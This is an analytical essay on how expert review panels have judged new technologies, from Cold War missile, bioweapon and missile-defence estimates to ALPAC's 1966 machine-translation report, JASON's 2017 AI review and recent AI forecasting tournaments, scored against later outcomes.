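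In 1999, analysts' forecasts for Iran ranged from a long-range missile test being likely before 2010 to a less than even chance of one by 2015. In a later edition of *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, most agencies still expected an Iranian threat within 15 years. A more sceptical view, which proved correct, was that Iran was unlikely to test such a missile successfully until after 2015.

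The phrase "could reach" also leaves out what the missile would carry. GAO cited one country's missile that could fly 90 per cent farther with a payload 70 per cent lighter. According to the 1999 estimate, a converted Taepo Dong-1 could reach the United States. But about two-thirds of its payload would have been the shell that protects a warhead during re-entry, which probably left too little for an early nuclear weapon. Thielmann recalls that critics mocked how small the payload was.

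The same confusion returned in 2025 and 2026. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency published a one-page graphic stating that Iran could develop a viable intercontinental missile by 2035 "should Tehran decide to pursue the capability". The Washington Times (2026) reported the graphic's projection for 2035 as a statement that Iran will field 60 such missiles by then. In February 2026 President Trump told Congress that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States. *Trump Iranian missile claim unsupported by U.S. intelligence, say sources* (Landay, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026) reported that the agency's assessment had not changed. One of the sources thought Iran would probably need up to eight years, even with Chinese or North Korean help.

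In March the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, gave another version of the forecast, telling senators that Iran had technology it could use to "begin to develop" such a missile before 2035 if it tried (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). That is a much weaker claim than saying Iran could finish one by then. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told PolitiFact that US intelligence had estimated since the mid-1990s that an Iranian missile was about ten years away. A conditional forecast like this can be renewed indefinitely, because each year without a missile may only mean that Iran has not yet decided to build one.

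False alarms about missiles also do harm. Thielmann says the Rumsfeld report and the 1998 launch built the political pressure that ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Russian missile defences. The Pentagon then rushed the GMD interceptors into service in 2004. North Korea did not test a missile able to reach the US mainland for another 13 years, which would have been enough time to test the interceptors first.

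### The weapons programme with nothing to photograph

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its work on them. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an officially civilian network of institutes. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

The clearest clue came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. US intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory there, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on biological weapons, found the Soviet account plausible in the 1980s. In 1992, after the Soviet collapse, he led a team to the city to map where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which showed that he had been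 wrong.

American officials had openly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but they underestimated the scale of its biological weapons programme. Western governments began to understand that scale only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. A second senior official, Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992 and described a programme much larger than most outsiders had imagined.

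The Gates panel could be confident about missiles because nobody can develop an intercontinental one without flying it. A biological weapons programme has no step that is as hard to hide. Its fermenters can also make vaccines, and its laboratories look like any others from above. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military value. That made it harder for Americans to believe that the Soviet Union would invest so much in them. Cherwell had made a similar mistake when he assumed that German engineers would choose the same fuel as the British.

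## How have expert panels judged AI itself?

During the Cold War, American officials wanted to know what Soviet scientists were publishing. Few American scientists read Russian, so the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for about ten years of research on translating it by computer. In 1963 the three agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Its 1966 report was one of the earliest expert reviews of what people now call AI.

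### Machine translation in 1966

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defines machine translation as a computer turning a foreign text into a useful English one, with no human translating or editing. The committee wrote that nobody had produced such a translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The Air Force ran a translation computer, but people had to correct its drafts, and the committee compared that service with human translators.

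| Service | Cost per 1,000 words | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force computer, with human correction | $36 | 109 days on average, 44 if urgent |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | Not given |
| Outside contractors | $33 | About 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 | 15 days for 50 pages |

The last of these was a government office that hired freelance translators. It charged by the English word and the others by the Russian word, so its price looks slightly too low in comparison. Even if 1,000 Russian words became 1,300 English ones, its price would be only about $21. The Air Force was paying more for a translation that was slower and, according to expert readers, worse.

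Leaving machine translations uncorrected shifted work to the reader. In one test, people reading uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21 per cent slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. With corrected machine translations, readers were 11 per cent slower and their comprehension was 13 per cent lower.

ALPAC also doubted that anyone needed machine translation. The office that hired freelance translators had 4,000 under contract but used only about 300 in an average month. Federal agencies spent about $13 million a year on translation, and by the committee's count they had spent $20 million over ten years on research into automating it. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, puts the research figure nearer $12 million or $13 million, because the committee's total included computer equipment and unrelated work.

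Hutchins has other complaints about the committee's methods. It printed samples from four current systems beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM, and remarked that the older sentences were more readable. This was an unfair measure of progress, since the 1954 system handled only a small set of chosen sentences and two of the newer systems were still prototypes. But the comparison helps explain why the sponsors had been so hopeful. They could learn as little from the demonstration about how a system would handle ordinary scientific text as the Pentagon can learn about how a missile would perform in combat from a test in which the testers planned the target's flight path.

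The committee also used evidence selectively when it discussed correcting machine translations. Of 22 translators who tried it, eight found it harder than translating, eight found it easier and six saw little difference. But the main text of the report quotes at length a physicist who had found it a waste of time. Two of the committee's members had given up research on machine translation after becoming disillusioned, and no member was still active in the field.

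According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) wrote that it might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". But Pierce had recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for research on language and computers. The report also praised simpler tools, such as the printed glossaries that a computer made for German military translators, who took 66 per cent longer on average without them. Some of the projects that ALPAC supposedly killed had already ended. Georgetown, for example, had received no money since 1963.

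Judged ten years later, the panel's negative verdict on machine translation was correct. In *Machine Translation*, Locke (1975) repeated a 1966 observation that computers could not predict meaning, and found it still true. The loss of American funding cannot fully explain the lack of progress, because researchers in other countries carried on. The best-known success of the 1970s was a Canadian system that translated weather forecasts, which use a tiny vocabulary.

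Fully automatic translation was available fifty years later. By late 2016, Google was moving its free translation service to neural networks, and people all over the world were reading uncorrected machine translations. ALPAC's verdict still doesn't count as wrong, because it covered only the immediate future. The committee quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible "some day".

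ALPAC's judgement about demand was worse. It could not see why anyone would spend so much to automate a trade with fewer than 5,000 workers. It counted only the translations that government agencies and American scientists were already requesting, so it left out the letters, menus and websites that people would want to read if translation were free. GAO's auditors made a similar mistake about GPS in 1977.

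### JASON's review of 2017

The Pentagon asked JASON about AI in 2016, when deep learning was advancing quickly. Deep learning trains a neural network, a program with many layers of simple units, by adjusting millions of numbers until its outputs match a large set of examples. The Pentagon also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which JASON defined as machines that can perform any task a human might do.

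The table scores the main claims in JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

| JASON's claim | Situation in late 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is weak on reliability and hard to verify | Still true of the best models | Right no |
| Policy limits self-driving cars more than technology does | Driverless taxis took years more engineering and serve only some cities | False alarm |
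| There is no sign of a revolution in AGI, and deep learning may affect it only modestly | Deep learning has produced general-purpose models | Miss |
| Only large organisations will be able to do much of the leading research | A few companies train the strongest models | Right yes |
| Five approaches, including rule-based systems and imitations of the brain, are not about to leap forward | None of the five leads the field | Right no |
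| AI is not an imminent threat to humankind | The forecast that JASON quoted runs to 2030 | Not yet known |

JASON's chapter on reliability is its best, because it explains why neural networks can fail. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of three million dimensions. Training divides that space into regions such as "panda" and "gibbon", and nobody can inspect all the boundaries. Researchers took a picture that a network identified as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. They calculated the tiny change to each pixel that would move the picture most directly towards "gibbon", and added those changes. The picture still looked like a panda to people, but the network now called it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

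JASON concluded that such pockets of error will always exist, and warned that a system that meets 80 per cent of a need may satisfy a business but not an army. The warning has held up well. The research group METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In May 2026 it estimated that one of the strongest models could complete tasks of three hours and six minutes 80 per cent of the time, which is impressive but still means that it fails at one in five.

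The claim about self-driving cars contradicts a later chapter of JASON's report, where the group wrote that the cars' performance was only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions and that military trucks would need at least a decade of difficult work. Readers who saw only the summary got the wrong version, as they did with the APS group's figure for chemical lasers.

JASON accurately described how narrow AI was in 2016, when one network labelled pictures, another played the board game Go, and progress in one field did little for the others. It was wrong to expect this to continue. Companies have since used deep learning to train single models that write software, translate and solve difficult mathematical problems. Artificial general intelligence, strictly defined as AI that can do any task a human might do, is arguably still some way off, but JASON was also wrong about where progress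 would come from.

The way the group defined its subject made this mistake easier. The group treated AGI as a small research field with few people and little money, and looked there for signs of a revolution. Its members noticed that people stop calling an ability "general intelligence" once a machine has it, and gave the example of Go, which a newspaper in 1997 had called a test of human-like intelligence. Yet they did much the same thing when they wrote that the machine that won at Go in 2016 had made no breakthrough in general cognition. Anyone who reclassifies each success this way can keep reporting no progress towards AGI.

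JASON also heard from few of the people doing the leading work. Only one of its 17 briefers, Peter Norvig of Google, worked for a company, although JASON found that the leading research was moving to large organisations that had the data and the chips.

JASON was most dismissive about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. It wrote that such threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, but cited no survey of them. In its request, the Pentagon had pointed out that many leading AI researchers had expressed concerns in an open letter. The press then overstated the verdict, as in ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. JASON argued that the warnings concerned AGI, while the rapid progress was happening elsewhere. Deep learning has since connected the two, so the argument no longer works, though the conclusion could still turn out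 to be right.

### The Persuasion Tournament

Neither ALPAC nor JASON gave probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for them in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the correct answers to 38 of the questions were known.

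Four of these questions concerned AI. Three were about its performance on tests: MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

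| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the forecasters made one large mistake about the pace of AI rather than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the experts' figures would have implied about a 1 in 500 chance of all four, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000.

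The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but this may not be because they understood it better. On climate technology, both groups expected too much, and the experts were further off. The median expert forecast that machines would capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast 320,000. The actual figure was 10,000. Experts may simply expect more of technologies in their own fields, which would make their forecasts more accurate only when progress is fast. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

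Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

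The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term warnings to believe. So far it has not been able to, because the most accurate short-term forecasters were about as worried about human extinction as the rest.

### A virology test and a laboratory

In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's estimate for 2028 as 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

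The experts surveyed thought AI at that level would raise the risk fivefold, and most thought it would not get there until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey and before the institute published the results.

But a high test score does not prove that a model is useful in a laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes forecasts that were wrong in the other direction. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the rest could also use mid-2025 AI models. Before the results came in, 77 forecasters estimated how many novices would complete all three tasks.

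| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results is small enough to be due to chance. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the truth, mostly because they thought almost a third of beginners could do the work without AI. They may have forgotten how hard it is to learn. They expected AI itself to raise the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double the rate.

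### Do experts always underestimate AI?

Experts have also overestimated progress in AI, so the tournament and the virology test do not justify adding a few years' progress to every expert judgment. In 1954 Leon Dostert, who led Georgetown's work on translation, suggested that computers might translate important kinds of text within three to five years. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both were wrong by decades. But they were enthusiasts promoting their own field, whereas ALPAC and JASON were reviewers whom a sponsor had asked to check such enthusiasm. Reviewers may therefore tend to make the opposite mistake, although two panels are too few to establish a pattern.

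More recent forecasts have also had mixed accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports predictions from 421 people, most early in their AI careers, who forecast at the start of 2025 where several measures would stand by the end of the year.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
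| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters expected fast progress, and on three of the five tests they were close or slightly too optimistic. They badly underestimated hacking ability and revenue. OpenAI also raised its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which they had given only a 30 per cent chance. Experts' forecasts of AI's practical use have been both too high and too low, since the novices in the laboratory gained less than forecast while the companies earned nearly twice as much.

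People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Half of Epoch AI's forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a seemingly easier standard, requiring AI to beat strong professionals at nearly all desk work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The middle half of the experts' probability ran from 2039 to 2065.

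These two groups cannot both be right about the pace, but results from 2025 do not show which one is. Forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well on that year's questions as those who expected them sooner. Some of the disagreement is over what the tests mean, since a person can expect nearly perfect scores soon and still think real jobs are much messier than test questions.

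The 2026 experts seem to have underestimated the pace of progress in one respect. They forecast that the length of task AI can complete with 80 per cent success, as measured by METR, would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of just over three hours before the survey had closed.

### Judging a snapshot or a trend

The underestimates most likely arose because people judged the systems in front of them and gave too little weight to how quickly those systems were improving. JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest because AGI was "not currently a rapidly advancing area". That described the field in 2016, but research money takes years to produce results, so the advice depended on how the field would progress over those years.

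JASON had much of the information it needed for a better forecast. Its report explains how to train a network to predict the next word of a sentence and notes that the network can then translate the sentence or answer questions about it. Companies later built their general-purpose models on next-word prediction. The report also says that networks become more accurate as they and their training data grow, and that computing power was the main limit on their size.

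The group seems to have treated that limit as fairly stable. It observed that developers chose networks they could train within two weeks on 8 to 16 chips, and that doubling the size of both the network and its training data would require four times as much computing. It expected most further gains to come from better designs for chips and networks. But a company can also buy more chips and wait longer. Using 16,000 chips for ten weeks, instead of 16 chips for two, provides 5,000 times as much computing, which is enough to make both the network and its training data about 70 times larger even if chips never improve. Vannevar Bush made much the same mistake in the 1940s when he treated the weight of a warhead as fixed.

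Following the trend of a single test score would not have been enough, however. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best score on the MATH benchmark for each of the next four years. For June 2022 they expected 12.7 per cent, nearly double the existing record of about 7. The actual best score was 50.3 per cent, after Google trained its Minerva model on a lot of mathematical text. In the first stage of the Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters who had not considered Minerva gave only a 5 per cent chance of a score above 55 per cent in 2024. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the record had reached 69.6 per cent by June 2023.

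Steinhardt admits that he also underestimated progress at first. In July 2022 he tried a different method. He listed the changes that could raise the score over the following year, such as larger models and more mathematical training data, and estimated how much each would add. The actual score fell close to the middle of his range. Because he had written down his reasoning, he could later trace one wrong estimate to having forgotten that larger models usually get more training data too.

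ALPAC also judged the technology as it stood at the time, and it was right for at least ten years. Computers were improving quickly in the 1960s too. If their performance doubled every two years, it would have risen 32-fold in ten, and a reviewer who relied on that trend might have promised good machine translation by 1976. Yngve saw that faster computers would not be enough. He expected them to make automatic translation cheap once it was possible, but thought that researchers still lacked basic knowledge and that nobody could guess when they would get it. In 1966 nobody knew how to turn more computing into better translations. By 2016 researchers had a method for turning more computing into better results with pictures, speech and text, and JASON had described it.

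## Which review practices went with right verdicts?

Judging a technology by its current state misled JASON about AI but worked well for ALPAC, so that practice alone cannot distinguish good reviews from bad ones. The table compares 18 verdicts and the practices behind them. Reviewers count as independent if they were outside the programme or agency they were reviewing. "Test" means that they carried out or requested a repeat of the key result, new measurements or a realistic trial. A dash means that the question did not arise or cannot be settled from the record.

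| Verdict | Mark | Independent | Saw the data | Calculated the gap | Test | Countermeasures | Date or odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUD, 1941: an atomic bomb is practicable | Right yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| US Academy, November 1941: a uranium bomb will work | Right yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Cherwell, 1943: the German rocket is probably a hoax | Miss | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | No |
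| Bush, 1945: no intercontinental missile for many years | Miss | Yes | – | No | – | – | No |
| Lexington Project, 1948: a nuclear aircraft in 15 years | Probable false alarm | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Oppenheimer's committee, 1949: a hydrogen bomb likely in five years | Right yes | Partly | Yes | No | – | – | Yes |
| Von Neumann's committee, 1954: an intercontinental missile by about 1960 | Right yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
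| ALPAC, 1966: no useful machine translation soon | Right no | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly |
| JASON, 1966: sensors can help close the Ho Chi Minh Trail | Mixed | No | Partly | – | Yes | – | No |
| Team B, 1976: Soviet forces growing fast | False alarm | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Carter, 1984: near-perfect missile defence is remote | Right no so far | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No |
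| APS, 1987: no beam defence before 2000 | Right no | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| US intelligence, 1995: no new missile threat to the mainland by 2010 | Right no | No | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998, read as a forecast | False alarm | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | Yes |
| JASON, 1999: no hafnium weapon within 20 years | Right no | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | – | Yes |
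| APS, 2003: no boost-phase defence within ten years | Right no | Yes | No | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| National Research Council, 2012: GMD is deficient | Right no so far | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | No |
| JASON, 2017: no sign of a revolution in general AI | Miss | Yes | Partly | No | – | – | No |

Eleven of these verdicts were right, or have been so far, and six were wrong or probably wrong. The sensor network fits neither group. Seventeen scored cases are too few to prove much, and most of them are famous. Whoever fills in the table knows how each case turned out, and may see more care in the panels that were right. Some panels also shared members, such as Richard Garwin, who served on both JASON and the Rumsfeld Commission, so the cases are not fully independent.

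### Independence

All six wrong verdicts came from independent reviewers, compared with seven of the eleven right ones. Vannevar Bush had no missile programme to protect, but he was still wrong about the intercontinental missile. The outsiders on the Rumsfeld Commission were less accurate than the government analysts whose work they checked.

This does not mean that independence makes reviewers worse. Nearly everyone in the table is independent, because governments mostly ask outsiders to do reviews. The table leaves out sponsors. The promoters of the railgun, beam weapons and the hafnium bomb all had a stake in the answer and were all too hopeful, and the outsiders did well by comparison. Independence seems to protect reviewers against wanting a programme to go ahead, but not against a mistaken assumption about a warhead or a rocket fuel.

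### When the reviewers design the weapon

Reviewers can also lose their independence partway through a job, as JASON did in 1966. The group had won Robert McNamara's trust with studies of the bombing of North Vietnam, which found that repair crews mended the damage as fast as American aircraft caused it. Palladium reports that nearly 100,000 people worked on repairs full-time. McNamara accepted the verdict and looked for another way to block the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

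JASON's members spent a summer studying earlier barriers, reconnaissance reports, prisoner transcripts and French colonial papers from as early as the 1890s. They concluded that a physical barrier would be pointless and proposed a system of their own. Aircraft would scatter noisemakers along the paths, and anyone who set one off would trigger detectors in the trees. The detectors would signal to aircraft circling overhead, which would relay the signal to a central computer. Operators there would call in an air strike if they judged the intruders hostile. The system would cost up to $1 billion.

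Military opinion ranged from sceptical to hostile, but McNamara visited JASON on Cape Cod and approved the plan sooner than the group wanted. This time the group's members had written the plan themselves, and Palladium's account mentions no one who looked for ways to defeat the sensors, as Garwin had done for the physical barrier. The sceptical officers came closest to doing so, but McNamara could easily attribute their doubts to dislike of an outsider's idea.

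A separate panel might have foreseen the faulty sensors and the air force's resistance by testing the system in a jungle and asking pilots whether they would accept targets from it. Reviewers often know a problem well enough to have good ideas about it, so forbidding them to make proposals would be wasteful. Their sponsor can ask someone else to review those proposals.

### Calculations, data and tests

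Calculating the requirement gap has the best record in the table. Seven panels clearly calculated how existing performance compared with what the mission needed, and all seven were right. Six of the 17 scored verdicts were wrong, so seven picked at random would all be right only 1.7 per cent of the time.

That figure makes the evidence for the practice look stronger than it is. The table compares six practices, and there is about a one in ten chance that at least one of them would look this good by luck. The result also depends on a single cell. Lord Cherwell reasoned from the weight of a steel rocket case, and if that counts as calculating the gap, the figure rises from 1.7 per cent to almost 9 per cent.

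There is still good reason to think calculations help, because other people can correct them, as James Chadwick did with the first British estimate of a bomb's critical mass. But some questions can't be answered by calculation. In 2017, JASON couldn't calculate how far AI was from general intelligence, because there was no agreed measure of it. Panels may therefore calculate most often when the question is already easy.

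Nine of the eleven right verdicts came from people who saw raw measurements or secret files, but so did three of the six wrong ones. Team B, for example, had the CIA's secret files but misread them. Access matters most when a claim rests on one measurement, as the claim for the hafnium bomb did. It mattered least to the physicists who studied boost-phase defence in 2003, because public figures for burn times and interceptor speeds were enough to show the problem.

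Only three of the scored panels ran or asked for tests, and all three were right. JASON's call for a decisive hafnium experiment is the best example, because it led to the Argonne tests. But a rule against approving anything without a full test would have blocked the atomic bomb, whose first full test came three weeks before Hiroshima.

A badly controlled test can also be worse than no test. The organisers of the TRIP hafnium experiment refused the controls Peter Zimmerman proposed, so outsiders had little reason to believe the later claim that the experiment had succeeded.

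### Opponents and dates

All four panels that examined countermeasures were right, but all four were judging missile defence, so their success may owe more to the subject than to the practice. Ashton Carter's table of laser satellites is a good example of the practice because it gives the number of extra satellites each Soviet response would require. Team B did it badly when it imagined a Soviet submarine detector without any evidence of one. Reviewers who assume an opponent can do anything will conclude that every defence fails and every alarm is justified, so they should say what a countermeasure would cost and whether anyone has built one.

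Eight of the right verdicts and three of the wrong ones came with a date or a probability. Those three wrong verdicts were all false alarms, while none of the three misses gave a date. This may be coincidence, but a reviewer who writes only that a technology is far off doesn't have to consider what would bring it closer. The 1949 hydrogen bomb forecast is the best example in favor of giving odds, and the Lexington Project's date for a nuclear aircraft is the most embarrassing of the mistakes.

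### Does mature technology keep programmes on budget?

GAO has much larger samples than this. Its auditors compared overruns in weapon programmes that began development with mature technology and in programmes that did not. Overruns don't show whether a weapon works, but the comparison is relevant to a frequent request from reviewers, that engineers demonstrate a technology before the government commits to it.

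GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) covers 54 programmes, and the 2006 report covers 52. The auditors called a programme mature if all its critical technologies had reached TRL 7, which means a prototype works in its real setting. Under Pentagon policy, TRL 6 was enough. GAO published the same comparison again in 2007.

| Growth in development cost since the first full estimate | Mature at the start | Immature at the start |
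|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9% | 41% |
| 2006 | 4.8% | 34.9% |
| 2006, by the Pentagon's looser standard | 18.8% | 34.6% |
| 2007 | 2.6% | 32.3% |

Schedules differed less. In the 2005 assessment, mature programmes ran seven months late on average and immature ones 13.

The average overrun of mature programmes is 4.8 per cent if maturity means level 7, GAO's standard, but 18.8 per cent if it means level 6. In 2006, 10 per cent of programmes met GAO's standard and 23 per cent met the looser one. If all programmes counted equally, those that had reached level 6 but not level 7 must have overrun by about 30 per cent to account for the difference. The same calculation using the averages for immature programmes gives about 37 per cent. Both estimates are rough, because GAO gave expensive programmes more weight, but on either figure programmes at level 6 did little or no better than those with less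 mature technology.

Maturity may not have caused the difference. The mature group had only about five programmes (10 per cent of 52), and the 2005 assessment names only three that had also passed their design review: new engines and other improvements for the C-5 cargo plane, an air-launched missile and a new version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. The immature group included the F-35 fighter and Future Combat Systems. A project to put new engines on an old aircraft would probably have stayed closer to its budget whatever rule its managers followed. The results from the three years are also not independent, because in 2006, 18 of the 26 programmes whose costs GAO could track from the start had also been in the previous year's group.

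Programme offices rated their own technology, and the auditors mostly did not check the ratings. The gap could look too small if managers exaggerated their readiness and so put troubled programmes in the mature group, or too large if managers blamed the technology in hindsight for an overrun. The ratings also did not account for unstable funding. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* found in 2010 that unusually stable programmes had mature technology, but also experienced managers, support from senior leaders, modest first versions and realistic estimates.

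Later results are mixed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) includes mature technology among the practices that went with better results, based on only 17 programmes. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) lists three practices with a statistically significant link to cost or schedule, which include holding an early design review but not mature technology. Unit costs fell by 13 per cent in programmes that held this review before development and rose by 34 per cent in those that did not. Mature technology may be missing from the 2020 list because so few programmes met the standard. In 2019, only three of 38 had reached level 7 by the time development began.

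Maturity probably does cause part of the difference, because a weapon's designers have to wait or redo their work when one component is unfinished. In early 2005 only one of the Airborne Laser's seven critical technologies was fully mature, and GAO warned that trouble fitting the parts together could delay its first attempt to shoot down a missile from 2005 to 2008. The laser succeeded in 2010, after the Pentagon had raised the limit on the main contract by $1.5 billion. Programme officials objected that the rating understated their progress because nobody could reproduce the laser's working conditions on the ground. The objection was fair, but the lack of realistic ground tests was also a reason to expect surprises in the air. The gap of about 30 percentage points still surely overstates what a typical manager would save by waiting for technologies to mature.

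### What happens to unwelcome reports

A panel can follow every good practice and still have no effect, because the sponsor decides what to do with the report and whether to hire the panel again. DARPA ended JASON's contract in 2002 because JASON had rejected three candidates for membership. According to Palladium, the candidates came from the technology industry and had unimpressive academic records. JASON kept control of its membership because it could find other customers, but a panel with a single sponsor would have had to accept the candidates or close.

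Palladium offers a more political explanation for the Pentagon's decision to drop JASON again in 2019. It suggests that Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's research chief, wanted to silence a rival source of advice. Griffin had clashed with the group over SDI in the 1980s. Palladium also contrasts JASON's findings on the unexplained illnesses of American officials in Cuba with those of the National Academies. JASON blamed crickets for noises recorded during the illnesses, while the Academies thought microwaves were the most likely cause of the illnesses themselves. But the Academies reported in December 2020, 20 months after the cut, so their findings cannot have prompted it. Griffin's quarrel with JASON over SDI may have played a part, though Palladium gives no direct evidence for this.

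Sponsors can also withhold a report's findings. In May 2009 JASON completed an unclassified 60-page study of the Pentagon's basic research. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) reported that officials released only a few paragraphs of it in response to a freedom-of-information request. They withheld the judgement that important parts of the research were "broken" and that more money would not fix them, as well as a finding that independent experts generally did not review the balance of the research. In their refusal letter, officials described the missing text as "subjective evaluations, opinions and recommendations" that they were still considering. Governments have some reason to protect advice while they weigh it, since advisers may otherwise be less frank, but the same reason would cover almost any review on which a sponsor had not yet acted. The public learned of the findings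 only because Congress quoted them in its report on that year's defence bill.

A similar dispute ended in August 2026. Congress had ordered a JASON study of how plutonium ages in nuclear weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains those weapons, tried to withhold parts of the unclassified summary. The agency says it urgently needs new plutonium cores to replace ageing ones. The full summary is now public, and the Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) that it undercuts the agency's case. The Union reads JASON as finding that ageing does not endanger the existing weapons. The Union is an interested party, since it campaigns against the new cores and had published much the same conclusion a year earlier, but other people can now compare its reading with JASON's words.

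If officials publish favourable reviews quickly and hold back critical ones, panels will look more approving than they are. Reviewers can correct the record themselves, but they risk a backlash. When JASON's members told journalists that the Pentagon had overstated their support for Brilliant Pebbles, SDI's leaders were furious, and the group's chairman tried to take back some of the members' comments. Agreeing on a publication date before the work begins would make selective release harder, because officials would have to commit to publishing before they knew the verdict.

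### Stopping points, and the ideas they might kill

In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin proposes several rules for buying new weapons. A programme's advocates should state the period over which they want to be judged, which should include debugging and run until the weapon is fully working. Managers should know enough engineering to question what they hear. Each programme should have go/no-go decision points tied to readiness levels. Independent experts and a red team should review it early and throughout. Funding should arrive in stages, as prototypes succeed.

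Lin does not test these rules on programmes that followed them, but earlier cases suggest how they might work. If DARPA had refused to discuss hafnium production until a team with no link to Collins had repeated the result, its production panel would never have met. The railgun case is less clear. Splitting the programme into stages would have saved money only if the navy had decided in advance how many shots a barrel must survive, because managers can always ask for another year when a programme is making progress.

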